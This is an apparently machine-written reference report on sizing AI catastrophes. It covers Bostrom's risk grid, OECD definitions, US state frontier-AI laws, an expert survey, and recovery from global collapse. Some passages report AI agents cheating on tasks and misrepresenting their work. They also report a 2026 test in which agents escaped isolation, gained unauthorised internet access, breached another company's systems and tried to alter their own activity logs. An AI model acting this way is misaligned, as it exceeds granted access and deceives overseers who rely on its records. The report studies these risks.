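# Catastrophic and Existential Risks in the Transition to Machine Superintelligence: Sizes of Catastrophe and Kinds of Coordination Failure

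## The transition to machine superintelligence and how the size of a catastrophe is described

Machine superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability across nearly all fields. No such system exists yet. A chess program that beats every human player is not superintelligent, because it surpasses people only at chess. IEEE's *hyper intelligence*, a topic page of the engineering association, makes the same distinction between systems that excel in "virtually all" domains and those that excel in a bounded set of tasks. The transition to superintelligence is the period in which AI develops from an assistant in human work into a superintelligence and society adjusts to it. The dangers in that period could range from a damaging accident to human extinction, and they differ in cause as well as size.

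### The transition and how far it had come by late 2026

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a possible transition in which developers build cheap, generally intelligent machines that can do almost all human work, including scientific research. Early superintelligent systems then build better ones. New inventions follow in medicine, energy and other fields, and economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. In the paper, first drafted in 2016, they assume this scenario and examine what would follow, without arguing that it will happen.

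Ten years later, data support parts of the sketch. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures on how much AI research is now done by AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reported that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Both measures are self-reported, and the share of work done by AI doesn't measure how much output has grown. The best systems could finish research tasks that take a human expert hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Chan and colleagues also note that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what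 they have done.

How long the rest of the transition would take depends a good deal on a feedback loop. AI systems that are better at AI research act as a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better systems. If this loop is strong enough, it compresses years of progress into months or less, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. But new ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which slows progress. Economists express the balance between these two effects as a number r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows over time if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At those values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about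 a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That condition about bottlenecks matters a great deal. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive computers, and if the experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software advances alone could not set off an explosion. Nobody has settled whether experiments must grow this way. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but they don't conclude that it is likely.

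Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Bostrom and colleagues ask for techniques that achieve this for superintelligent AI without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance, since developers may otherwise skip them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to write, defines misalignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities against human intentions, values or norms. The intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a system that is well aligned with its owner can still do terrible things to everybody else if the owner wants it to.

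One example of misalignment comes from July 2026, when OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents working on tests of their hacking skills, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, agents went outside the scope of the task by coordinating over a makeshift message board, gaining unauthorised internet access, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and trying to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

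### Hazard, harm, risk and probability

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that an AI system is safe, sets out terms that safety engineers used for dangerous systems long before modern AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Harm covers physical and environmental damage and, increasingly, some psychological damage. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose a company has an AI model that can design a dangerous virus. The model is the hazard, its theft by terrorists would be a hazardous event, and the deaths in the resulting epidemic would be the harm. Bengio and colleagues use "hazard" for the event or activity itself, but they define risk in the same way.

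A severe hazard can therefore pose a small risk, if the harm is very unlikely. Analysts can estimate the probability of a car accident by counting past cases, but no society has ever gone through a transition to superintelligence, so probability here means a reasonable degree of belief given the available evidence. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a cave that may house a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for a person who cannot tell. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which first set out Bostrom's classification, gives a historical case. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still considers the test risky because the people who had to decide did not yet know this.

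Degrees of belief must also allow for mistakes in the analysis. In a made-up example, experts calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their calculation contains a fatal flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The possible flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or ten in a million, which brings the total to about eleven in a million. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. Bostrom thinks this is often true of unlikely disasters with very large consequences, especially when the technology is new. This is a reason to be cautious about reassuringly small estimates, but the probability of a flaw is itself a matter of judgement.

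### Bostrom's grid of scope and intensity

The 2002 paper describes the magnitude of a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly each member of the group would be affected, and probability is the best current subjective estimate that the bad outcome will occur. Scope and intensity together give six cells, and Bostrom puts one example in each:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
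|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

An endurable harm is one that the victims can recover from or find ways to cope with. A terminal harm either annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of living the life they aspire to. Harms of the second kind include permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime prison sentence for a single person, and permanent enslavement for a people. The cell marked X holds existential risks, which threaten humanity as a whole with extinction or with a permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

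"Endurable" is an unfortunate word for some of the events it covers. Bostrom applies it to a world war fought with conventional weapons and to a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that such events would be horrible and could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. The same event can therefore belong in two cells, depending on whose fate is considered.

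The table leaves out probability because showing it would require a third axis. Two risks in the same cell can differ enormously in how likely they are. Bostrom adds that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can significantly raise or lower its probability. For example, a burst of radiation from a distant star and an engineered virus might be equally deadly and equally probable, but people can prevent only the virus.

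*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes the ranking that the grid implies. It argues that Bostrom's scheme puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category, and that genocide cannot count as existential because it destroys only one part of humanity. The grid does give genocide the highest intensity, and ranks it lower only in scope. But Bostrom's own text supports the objection by calling even the worst historical catastrophes, seen from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". A reader can use the grid to describe the sizes of catastrophes without accepting that order of importance.

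A more technical problem is that scope has come to include time. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković later added a "transgenerational" row above the global one. *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that the personal, local and global rows describe how far a harm spreads in space, while the new row is a different kind of category. Bostrom's 2012 version goes further. It has five levels of scope, the highest being "pan-generational" (affecting all or almost all future generations), and three levels of severity: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. Scope now counts people who are not yet born, so a harm can gain scope merely by lasting. For simplicity, this report uses scope to mean how many people a harm reaches, and severity to mean how badly and how permanently it affects each of them.

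### Three separate dangers of the transition

Such a grid does not show where a catastrophe comes from. The paper by Bostrom and colleagues is more useful for that, although classifying dangers was not its main purpose. Bostrom and colleagues wanted policy conclusions that people of very different political views could accept, so they used what they call a "vector field" approach. If a person now gives weight X to an aim such as economic equality, the special circumstances of the transition, Y, should change that weight to f(X). The paper is about f, the direction in which these circumstances should move people from wherever they start.

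Guaranteed income is an example. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output would be enough to pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year. The case for such a payment would then be stronger than it is today for both enthusiastic and lukewarm supporters. The paper acknowledges that the approach fails where no common pattern exists, because f would be just a lookup table if every ideology needed its own separate answer.

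Bostrom and colleagues use "efficiency" to cover whatever protects or enlarges the total available to everyone. Under this heading they treat three dangers separately, including destruction caused by AI itself and catastrophic global coordination failure. They think it plausible that the risk of AI-caused destruction, including human extinction, would not be very small, and they would judge any policy partly by how much good safety work it leads to. A coordination failure is an outcome that all or most parties would have avoided if they could have agreed on a joint course of action and kept to it. In case nothing milder would avert such a catastrophe, they want the world to be capable of stabilisation, meaning drastic measures such as global surveillance or centralised control.

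Turbulence, the last of the three, is the strain that fast and large changes put on institutions. Governments rush bad laws through, or good laws don't keep pace with the changes. Existing agreements weaken, and long-range planning gets harder. Bostrom and colleagues expect the trouble to be worse between states than within them, because international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to work out. The losses might be temporary or might raise the chance of a worse long-term future.

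These dangers are worth separating because they need different remedies. A treaty would not repair a system whose goals its developers got wrong, and two states could still go to war over AI even if alignment techniques improved. But the dangers also affect one another. A fast transition makes coordination failures more likely, even if every AI system does what its developers intend, because turbulence erodes the agreements that coordination depends on.

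There is no agreed list of causes. Chan and colleagues name three ways in which an intelligence explosion would increase risk: capabilities grow faster than society's capacity to steer and adapt, humans lose oversight and control, and checks on power erode. The first resembles turbulence and the second resembles AI-induced destruction. The third is closest to what Bostrom and colleagues call concentration, which they discuss under the distribution of wealth and power, separately from the other dangers.

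### Two questions and a working scale

Any bad outcome of the transition can be described by the size of the catastrophe and by the failure that produced it, and knowing one is not enough to determine the other. For example, a race between two companies could end in a costly software failure or in a superintelligent system that nobody can stop. A million deaths could result from a war between states or from one small group with a virus.

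Bostrom's grid is too coarse at the lower end for the first question. A flood that kills ninety people and a civil war that kills nine hundred thousand both count as local. Laws, company policies and surveys use numerical thresholds, but these differ, and "small-scale" and "medium-scale" catastrophe have no standard definition. The scale below is this reference's own convention, meant only to keep the terms consistent across sections.

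| Band | Working definition |
|---|---|
| Small-scale catastrophe | Up to about 100 deaths or $100 million of damage |
| Medium-scale catastrophe | From there up to about 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage |
| Global catastrophe | Harm above the medium band from which humanity could still recover |
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become |

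Deaths and damage are alternative measures, so a cyberattack that kills nobody can still count by its cost. The thresholds are round numbers, and nothing changes abruptly at the hundredth death. The line between the two highest bands depends instead on whether humanity can recover, which a death count alone cannot establish. A disaster that killed two million people in a single country would be a "global" catastrophe on this scale because of its death toll, but a local one on Bostrom's grid.

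The table sorts outcomes by size, regardless of how likely they are, so extinction belongs to the highest band even if the chance of it is remote, and a data breach belongs to the lowest even if it is nearly certain. How much attention either deserves also depends on how likely it is and whether anyone can do something about it.

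## Small-scale and medium-scale catastrophes

The two lower bands of the working scale cover harms of up to about a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. Lawmakers have set their thresholds for advanced AI well inside this range, although they often call harms above those thresholds "catastrophic". Other bodies use the same word for harms thousands of times larger, so it is important to check what each threshold measures and what it is for.

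### Incidents, hazards and disasters

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has proposed definitions to give governments a common vocabulary for discussing AI incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out these definitions, drawing on a review of over 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The experts and officials involved deliberated for more than 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, a post on the OECD's AI website.

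Their basic distinction is between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. For example, a self-driving car running a red light is a hazard if it hits nobody and an incident if it breaks a cyclist's arm.

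The harms that count are injury to health (including mental health), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. Perset and Aranda adapted the definition of disaster from the United Nations and the Red Cross.

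None of the OECD definitions sets a numerical threshold above one. A single death is enough for a serious incident, and whether an event is a disaster depends on which community suffers it. Thirty deaths caused by a faulty AI controller at a water plant may well be a disaster in an island town with one clinic, but probably not if they were spread across a large country's hospitals. Both events would be small-scale catastrophes on the working scale. The OECD terms are therefore useful for deciding whether harm has occurred and whether a community needs outside help, but not for separating small-scale catastrophes from medium-scale ones.

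They do settle how to count harm spread across several incidents, which the working scale left open. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" in the definition because smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. If the same dosing error in the same software kills three patients in each of fifty hospitals, it makes sense to count 150 deaths from one cause, a medium-scale catastrophe, rather than fifty separate accidents.

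### What three American states call catastrophic

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Developers must comply with the New York and Illinois laws from 1 January 2027.

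AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a certain size in a single incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two.

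| Term | Text and date | Wording of the threshold | Where the threshold falls on the working scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Perset and Aranda, May 2024 | "injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people", among other harms | No minimum size |
| Serious AI incident | Perset and Aranda, May 2024 | "the death of a person or serious harm to the health of a person", among other harms | Small-scale, from one death |
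| AI disaster | Perset and Aranda, May 2024 | "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources" | Depends on the community |
| Catastrophic risk (California) | AGORA, enacted 29 September 2025 | "more than 50 people" dead or seriously injured, or "more than one billion dollars" of property damage | Small-scale by deaths, medium-scale by damage |
| Catastrophic risk (New York) | New York State Senate, amended 27 March 2026 | "more than fifty people" dead or seriously injured, or "more than one billion dollars" of property damage | Small-scale by deaths, medium-scale by damage |
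| Catastrophic risk (Illinois) | Illinois General Assembly, signed 6 July 2026 | "more than 50 people" dead or seriously injured, or "more than $1,000,000,000" of property damage | Small-scale by deaths, medium-scale by damage |

A cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage and kills nobody can count as catastrophic under the laws of all three states. In this report it is a medium-scale catastrophe, well below the $100 billion in damage at which the global band begins. A chemical weapon attack that kills sixty people can also count as catastrophic in law, but its death toll makes it only a small-scale catastrophe here.

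The low threshold makes sense because the definition determines which risks large developers must assess and publish plans for, and is part of the definition of the events they must report. A threshold of a million deaths would be useless for that purpose. The exact figure is more arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage.

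These states define a catastrophic risk by how the harm happens as well as by its size. The model must either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. An ordinary malfunction does none of these things, so if a hospital's AI system miscalculated doses and sixty patients died, the harm would be large enough but would probably fall outside the definition. Lawful activity of the federal government is also exempt, whatever the death toll. In New York, a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage, so a $40 billion fall in a developer's market value after an accident would not by itself meet the threshold.

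Researchers sometimes use "catastrophic" for something far larger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies it to widespread risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Its lower level, "individual and local", ranges from a biased hiring decision to a regional power cut. Neither level clearly fits an event that kills 200,000 people in one country, which the medium band is meant to cover. The paper doesn't apply the 10% figure strictly, since it gives the crippling of a single nation's financial system as an example of a catastrophic risk.

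### The 2026 survey of 272 experts

The borders of the two lower bands are closest to those in a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm they expected from 24 kinds of AI risk between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their ratings. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

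Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, which let them indicate that the harm would probably be moderate but might be terrible. One expert on discrimination by AI systems, for example, put 70% on "substantial" harm and 30% on "severe".

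The rubric, printed in the study's supplement, describes each level for ten areas of harm. Three of them are enough to show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
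| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

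The small-scale band has the same upper limit as the rubric's "substantial" harm, and the global band has the same lower limit as its "catastrophic" harm. The rubric also suggests a floor of one death or about $1 million of damage, which the working scale otherwise lacks. Below that floor, it seems wrong to call an event a catastrophe of any size. Just above it, "catastrophe" is a technical label, since nobody would ordinarily use the word for a single fatal car crash.

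The table omits losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but the six experts who tested the survey found this too low, because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the "severe" level where it was. They decided against a sixth level because it would have made the task harder without adding much precision. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion therefore had no correct answer. The working scale places such a loss in the medium band.

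None of these thresholds should be read as an exchange rate between lives and money. The upper limit of the small-scale band pairs 100 deaths with $100 million, or $1 million per death. The ratio is $100,000 per death at the upper limit of the medium-scale band, while the state laws pair 50 people with $1 billion, or $20 million per person.

#### What the experts expected

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under "business as usual", meaning no additional measures against AI risks. For the five risks with the highest mean severity, the average estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (such as deception, weapons design or self-copying), 21% for the deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the concentration of power, 16.6% for racing between developers or states, and 12.8% for false information.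 The intervals around these averages are wide. For dangerous capabilities, the interval is about 17% to 26%.

Experts gave dangerous capabilities a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 and put 78.5% of the probability below the catastrophic level. If that mean is the average of the five levels weighted by their probability, the levels below catastrophic average (3.49 − 5 × 0.215) / 0.785, or about 3.1. So apart from the worst case, experts typically expected one of the most feared risks to cause "substantial" harm, which is small-scale in this report. Saeri and colleagues likewise report that expected harm clustered around "substantial", and that experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level. The mean also gives that level little weight, because a catastrophic outcome raises the average only slightly more than a severe one does, though it may be hundreds of times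 larger.

An expert estimating the chance of a catastrophe could have been thinking of $100 billion in losses or a collapse of democracy, so a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe is not a 21.5% chance of a million deaths. The experts also estimated the harm from each risk over five years, whereas the state laws require a single incident. One participant doubted that practical measures could keep the cost of discriminatory AI decisions below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that comes to $100 billion, which is catastrophic on the rubric even though no single event would be. Cumulative losses of this kind may partly explain the high estimates for risks that are hard to picture as disasters. A reader also can't combine the 18 figures into a chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, because the outcomes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a joint estimate.

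Saeri and colleagues also asked about a scenario in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, 9% for misaligned AI (down eight points) and 7% for racing. It also stayed above 10% for environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and the concentration of power (11%), and it did not fall below 5% for any risk.

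It is hard to say how much of this reflects real confidence in safety measures. The largest falls came in risks that started high and so had more room to fall. The scenario description was deliberately brief, so experts may have had very different policies in mind. The researchers didn't ask which measures would work.

The panel agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. It rated AI users and the general public as most vulnerable, and it assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. When all the experts could choose their three greatest worries from the full list, no risk was chosen by a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this vote but only twentieth by severity, so the severity rubric may leave out something the experts care about.

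#### How far to trust the numbers

The panel consisted of AI risk specialists with no record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues point out that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and each panelist rated the dangers they had chosen to study. About 79% of the panelists who gave a region came from Europe or North America.

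The researchers compared their results with forecasting platforms and found them "broadly consistent" within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, because estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. The two sets of figures therefore don't contradict each other, and the difference shows that estimates depend heavily on the threshold for a catastrophe. The researchers warn that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across the 10% line.

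The survey is good evidence that many informed people consider medium-scale and larger harm from AI within five years a serious possibility, but much weaker evidence for any particular percentage. The survey's top level includes both a disaster from which humanity recovers and human extinction, so the results don't show how the experts would have divided the probability between the two highest bands.

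### Sizing the Hugging Face breach

The breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking skills, was an incident in the OECD's terms. Breaking into another company's systems is a harm to property and very likely a breach of legal obligations. Perset and Aranda's definition covers development as well as use, and interactions between systems as well as single malfunctions, so it includes a breach by many AI systems acting together while still under test.

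On the working scale, the breach was at most small-scale unless the damage exceeded $100 million. Chan and colleagues describe intrusions into computers and attempts to alter records, none of which put anyone in direct physical danger. If the investigation and repairs cost less than about $1 million, the breach falls below the scale's floor and was not a catastrophe. To meet California's definition of catastrophic, it would have needed to cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

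Even so, it might count as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report under the state laws. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and theft of a model or loss of control over it if someone is hurt. But one clause applies even without injury, when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Attempts to tamper with transcripts seem to fit this clause. However, it excludes behaviour within an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and lawyers could argue over whether a test of hacking skills was designed to elicit deception of the company running the test.

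A standard based only on physical harm would miss such cases. If a model escaped its developer's control but harmed and deceived nobody, the clause on loss of control would not apply, because it requires death or bodily injury. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but 24 hours in all three if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

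Whether the breach was also a near miss depends on what else could plausibly have happened. Under the OECD's definitions, one event can be both an incident, because of the harm it did, and a hazard, because of the harm it could have led to. Agents that can leave their test environment and enter another company's network could, in principle, have entered a hospital's. How likely that was depends on how they chose their target and what would have stopped them, and the actual damage is a poor guide to either. Recording the breach as a catastrophe because of what similar agents might do one day would be equally misleading, because that confuses the size of an outcome with its probability.

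### Harms that deaths and dollars measure badly

Suppose an AI-run disinformation campaign swings a national election in a country of fifty million people. Because nobody dies and no property is damaged, the event doesn't register on the working scale or meet the thresholds in the three state laws. Perset and Aranda do cover it, although they don't give it a size. It counts as a disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and elsewhere it can count as harm to communities.

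The survey's rubric puts different kinds of harm on the same set of levels, with odd results. Election interference is a "minor" harm, level with a loss of between $10,000 and $1 million, a comparison few citizens of the country would accept. The privacy column has the opposite problem. A breach that affects more than a million people is "severe", so a leak of two million patients' records is on the same level as a disaster that kills half a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not match across areas, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

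Scope and severity are a better guide to the stolen election than either unit. The scope is all fifty million people who live under the new government, and the severity depends on what happens next. If a court annuls the vote and the country holds a new one within months, most people suffer a brief and reversible wrong, and "small-scale" seems right. If the winner uses the office to abolish later elections, the same fifty million people may lose their political rights for decades, which is at least a medium-scale catastrophe even if nobody dies in the takeover. Two careful people using this method could place the same election in different bands, but a count of zero deaths would be more misleading.

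Death tolls also leave out serious injuries, though this problem is easier to fix. A contaminated product might permanently blind 5,000 people without killing anyone. That number of victims is a hundred times the threshold in the state laws, which treat serious injury and death alike. The event belongs in the medium band because the harm to each victim is severe and irreversible.

Some harms fall outside all of these schemes. None of the ten areas in the survey covers harm to animals for their own sake, or to AI systems, if any can suffer. Saeri and colleagues did ask about the welfare of AI systems, but the experts found the question hard to answer with a rubric made for human victims. The researchers left these ratings out of their main figures and caution against reading the low scores as a judgement that the issue is unimportant. The working scale also omits these harms, since it counts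 only human deaths and people's losses in dollars.

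## Global catastrophes from which humanity could recover

On the working scale, a global catastrophe causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, but humanity could recover from it. Researchers and lawmakers have set very different lower boundaries. The upper boundary is harder to study because humanity has recovered from every past catastrophe.

### Where a global catastrophe begins

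Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They count an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, even if some region escapes unscathed, but not an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage. They deliberately leave the range between these figures vague, and the working scale's line at a million deaths falls inside it. Some readers, including Baum (2009) in a review of the book, have treated the higher figure as a threshold.

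Even by the higher figure, global catastrophes have happened many times. Bostrom and Ćirković's list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza pandemic, both world wars, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, and the deaths of Native Americans from smallpox and other diseases after European colonizers arrived.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, that cancer kills about 10 million people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet the definition based on 10 million deaths doesn't seem to cover either. They infer that it covers only new events with a sudden onset, which would exclude gradual harm such as climate change. That reading is stricter than the book's own list, which includes the epidemics in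 the Americas that went on for generations. Willis and colleagues themselves count slow harm, such as a civilization that gradually collapses as people build AI into critical infrastructure.

Congress had ordered such an assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022). The Act covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", but sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. According to ProPublica's *S.4488* (2022), the Senate bill also covered events that would "destroy" civilization, but the final definition omits that word. Because the Act reserves "existential risk" for human extinction, a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be at most a global catastrophe under the Act, whereas this report counts it as an existential one.

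Other definitions use a share of humanity. Grey and Segerie's threshold is roughly 10% of humanity being "affected", which can include survivors. One of their historical examples, the 1918 pandemic, killed 50 to 100 million people, or about 3% to 6% of the world's population at the time. It meets the threshold only if people who fell ill or suffered in other ways also count.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which argues that some future technology might devastate civilization by default, sets the highest threshold. It defines "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as a fall of more than 50% in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much higher than a book introducing the whole range of global risks would need, because Bostrom wanted to know which disasters would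 be bad enough to justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance.

The table converts these thresholds into numbers of people, taking today's population as roughly 8 billion.

| Source | Threshold | People today |
|---|---|---|
| Working scale | More than about 1 million deaths | 1 million dead |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, clear example | 10 million deaths | 10 million dead |
| US Act of 2022 | Civilization harmed or set back globally | No figure |
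| Grey and Segerie | About 10% of humanity affected | 800 million affected |
| Bostrom, 2019 | 15% of humanity killed, or equivalent | 1.2 billion dead |

Bostrom's 2019 threshold for deaths is 120 times the 10 million that he and Ćirković used, and 1,200 times the lower limit of the global band. His economic threshold is the loss of half of world output for a decade. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so that loss would be more than $500 trillion, over 50 times the $10 trillion threshold in the 2008 book.

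Thresholds based on population shares also change how past events compare with future ones. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, which would be 240 million people today. The war easily passes the threshold of 10 million deaths but falls far short of the threshold of 15% of the population.

### What recovery would require

Willis and colleagues define the collapse of civilization as a relatively rapid breakdown of social and political order, generally accompanied by mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of government. If survivors rebuilt, the collapse would count as a global catastrophe. But a collapse could also lead to extinction. For example, survivors might no longer be able to deflect an asteroid, or nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens might remain after the institutions that guarded them were gone.

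To recover, humanity would first need enough survivors. Willis and colleagues note that some research counts humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. The survivors would also need land and a climate that could feed them, and enough knowledge and materials to restart farming and eventually industry.

Humanity can recover from a disaster only if its cause stops. Influenza pandemics and wars end, but a hostile AI system that still controlled weapons and factories could prevent rebuilding for as long as it kept running, even if most people had survived. The number of survivors would then be a poor guide to the chance of recovery.

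Recovery also has no deadline. Suppose a collapse is followed by a thousand years of subsistence farming and then by a new industrial civilization. The collapse still falls in the global band, although some forty generations would have lived and died before the recovery. People living in the first century after the collapse would have no way of knowing which band it belonged to.

#### What history can and cannot show

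The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population without ending European civilization. Industrial countries devastated by the Second World War rebuilt within a few decades. These cases are good evidence that an enormous death toll doesn't by itself make a society collapse permanently.

The recoveries from the plague and the Second World War are weaker evidence about a future global collapse. The plague left fields, buildings and tools intact, and most Europeans lived close to the land that fed them. A modern city depends on electricity, fuel and distant suppliers, so its residents could starve even if the city itself were undamaged. After 1945, countries in ruins could get help from the United States, whose industry had survived the war, but a worldwide collapse would leave no one outside it to help.

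The historical record is also biased in a way that more research can't fully correct. Only a species that has survived can study its past, so the record would contain no human extinction even if humanity had come close several times and survived by luck. Bostrom and Ćirković list this "observation selection effect" among the special difficulties of assessing existential risks.

Humanity as a whole can recover from a catastrophe while some peoples suffer permanent losses. After the colonization of the Americas, the world's population eventually grew far beyond its earlier level, but some of the societies that the colonizers and their diseases destroyed never returned.

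#### Research on recovery from collapse

Grey and Segerie consider an unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely, citing a 2020 analysis by Luisa Rodriguez. She mainly examined whether a collapse would lead directly to extinction within decades. Scattered groups of survivors could avoid extinction and still never rebuild an industrial society, so her analysis is stronger evidence for survival than for full recovery.

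Willis and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the processes by which civilization might or might not recover are "poorly understood", though they note that some scholars expect humanity to recover. Existing research gives reason to doubt that collapse would quickly kill everyone, but it doesn't support a figure such as a 90% chance of recovery, because there has never been a global collapse to study.

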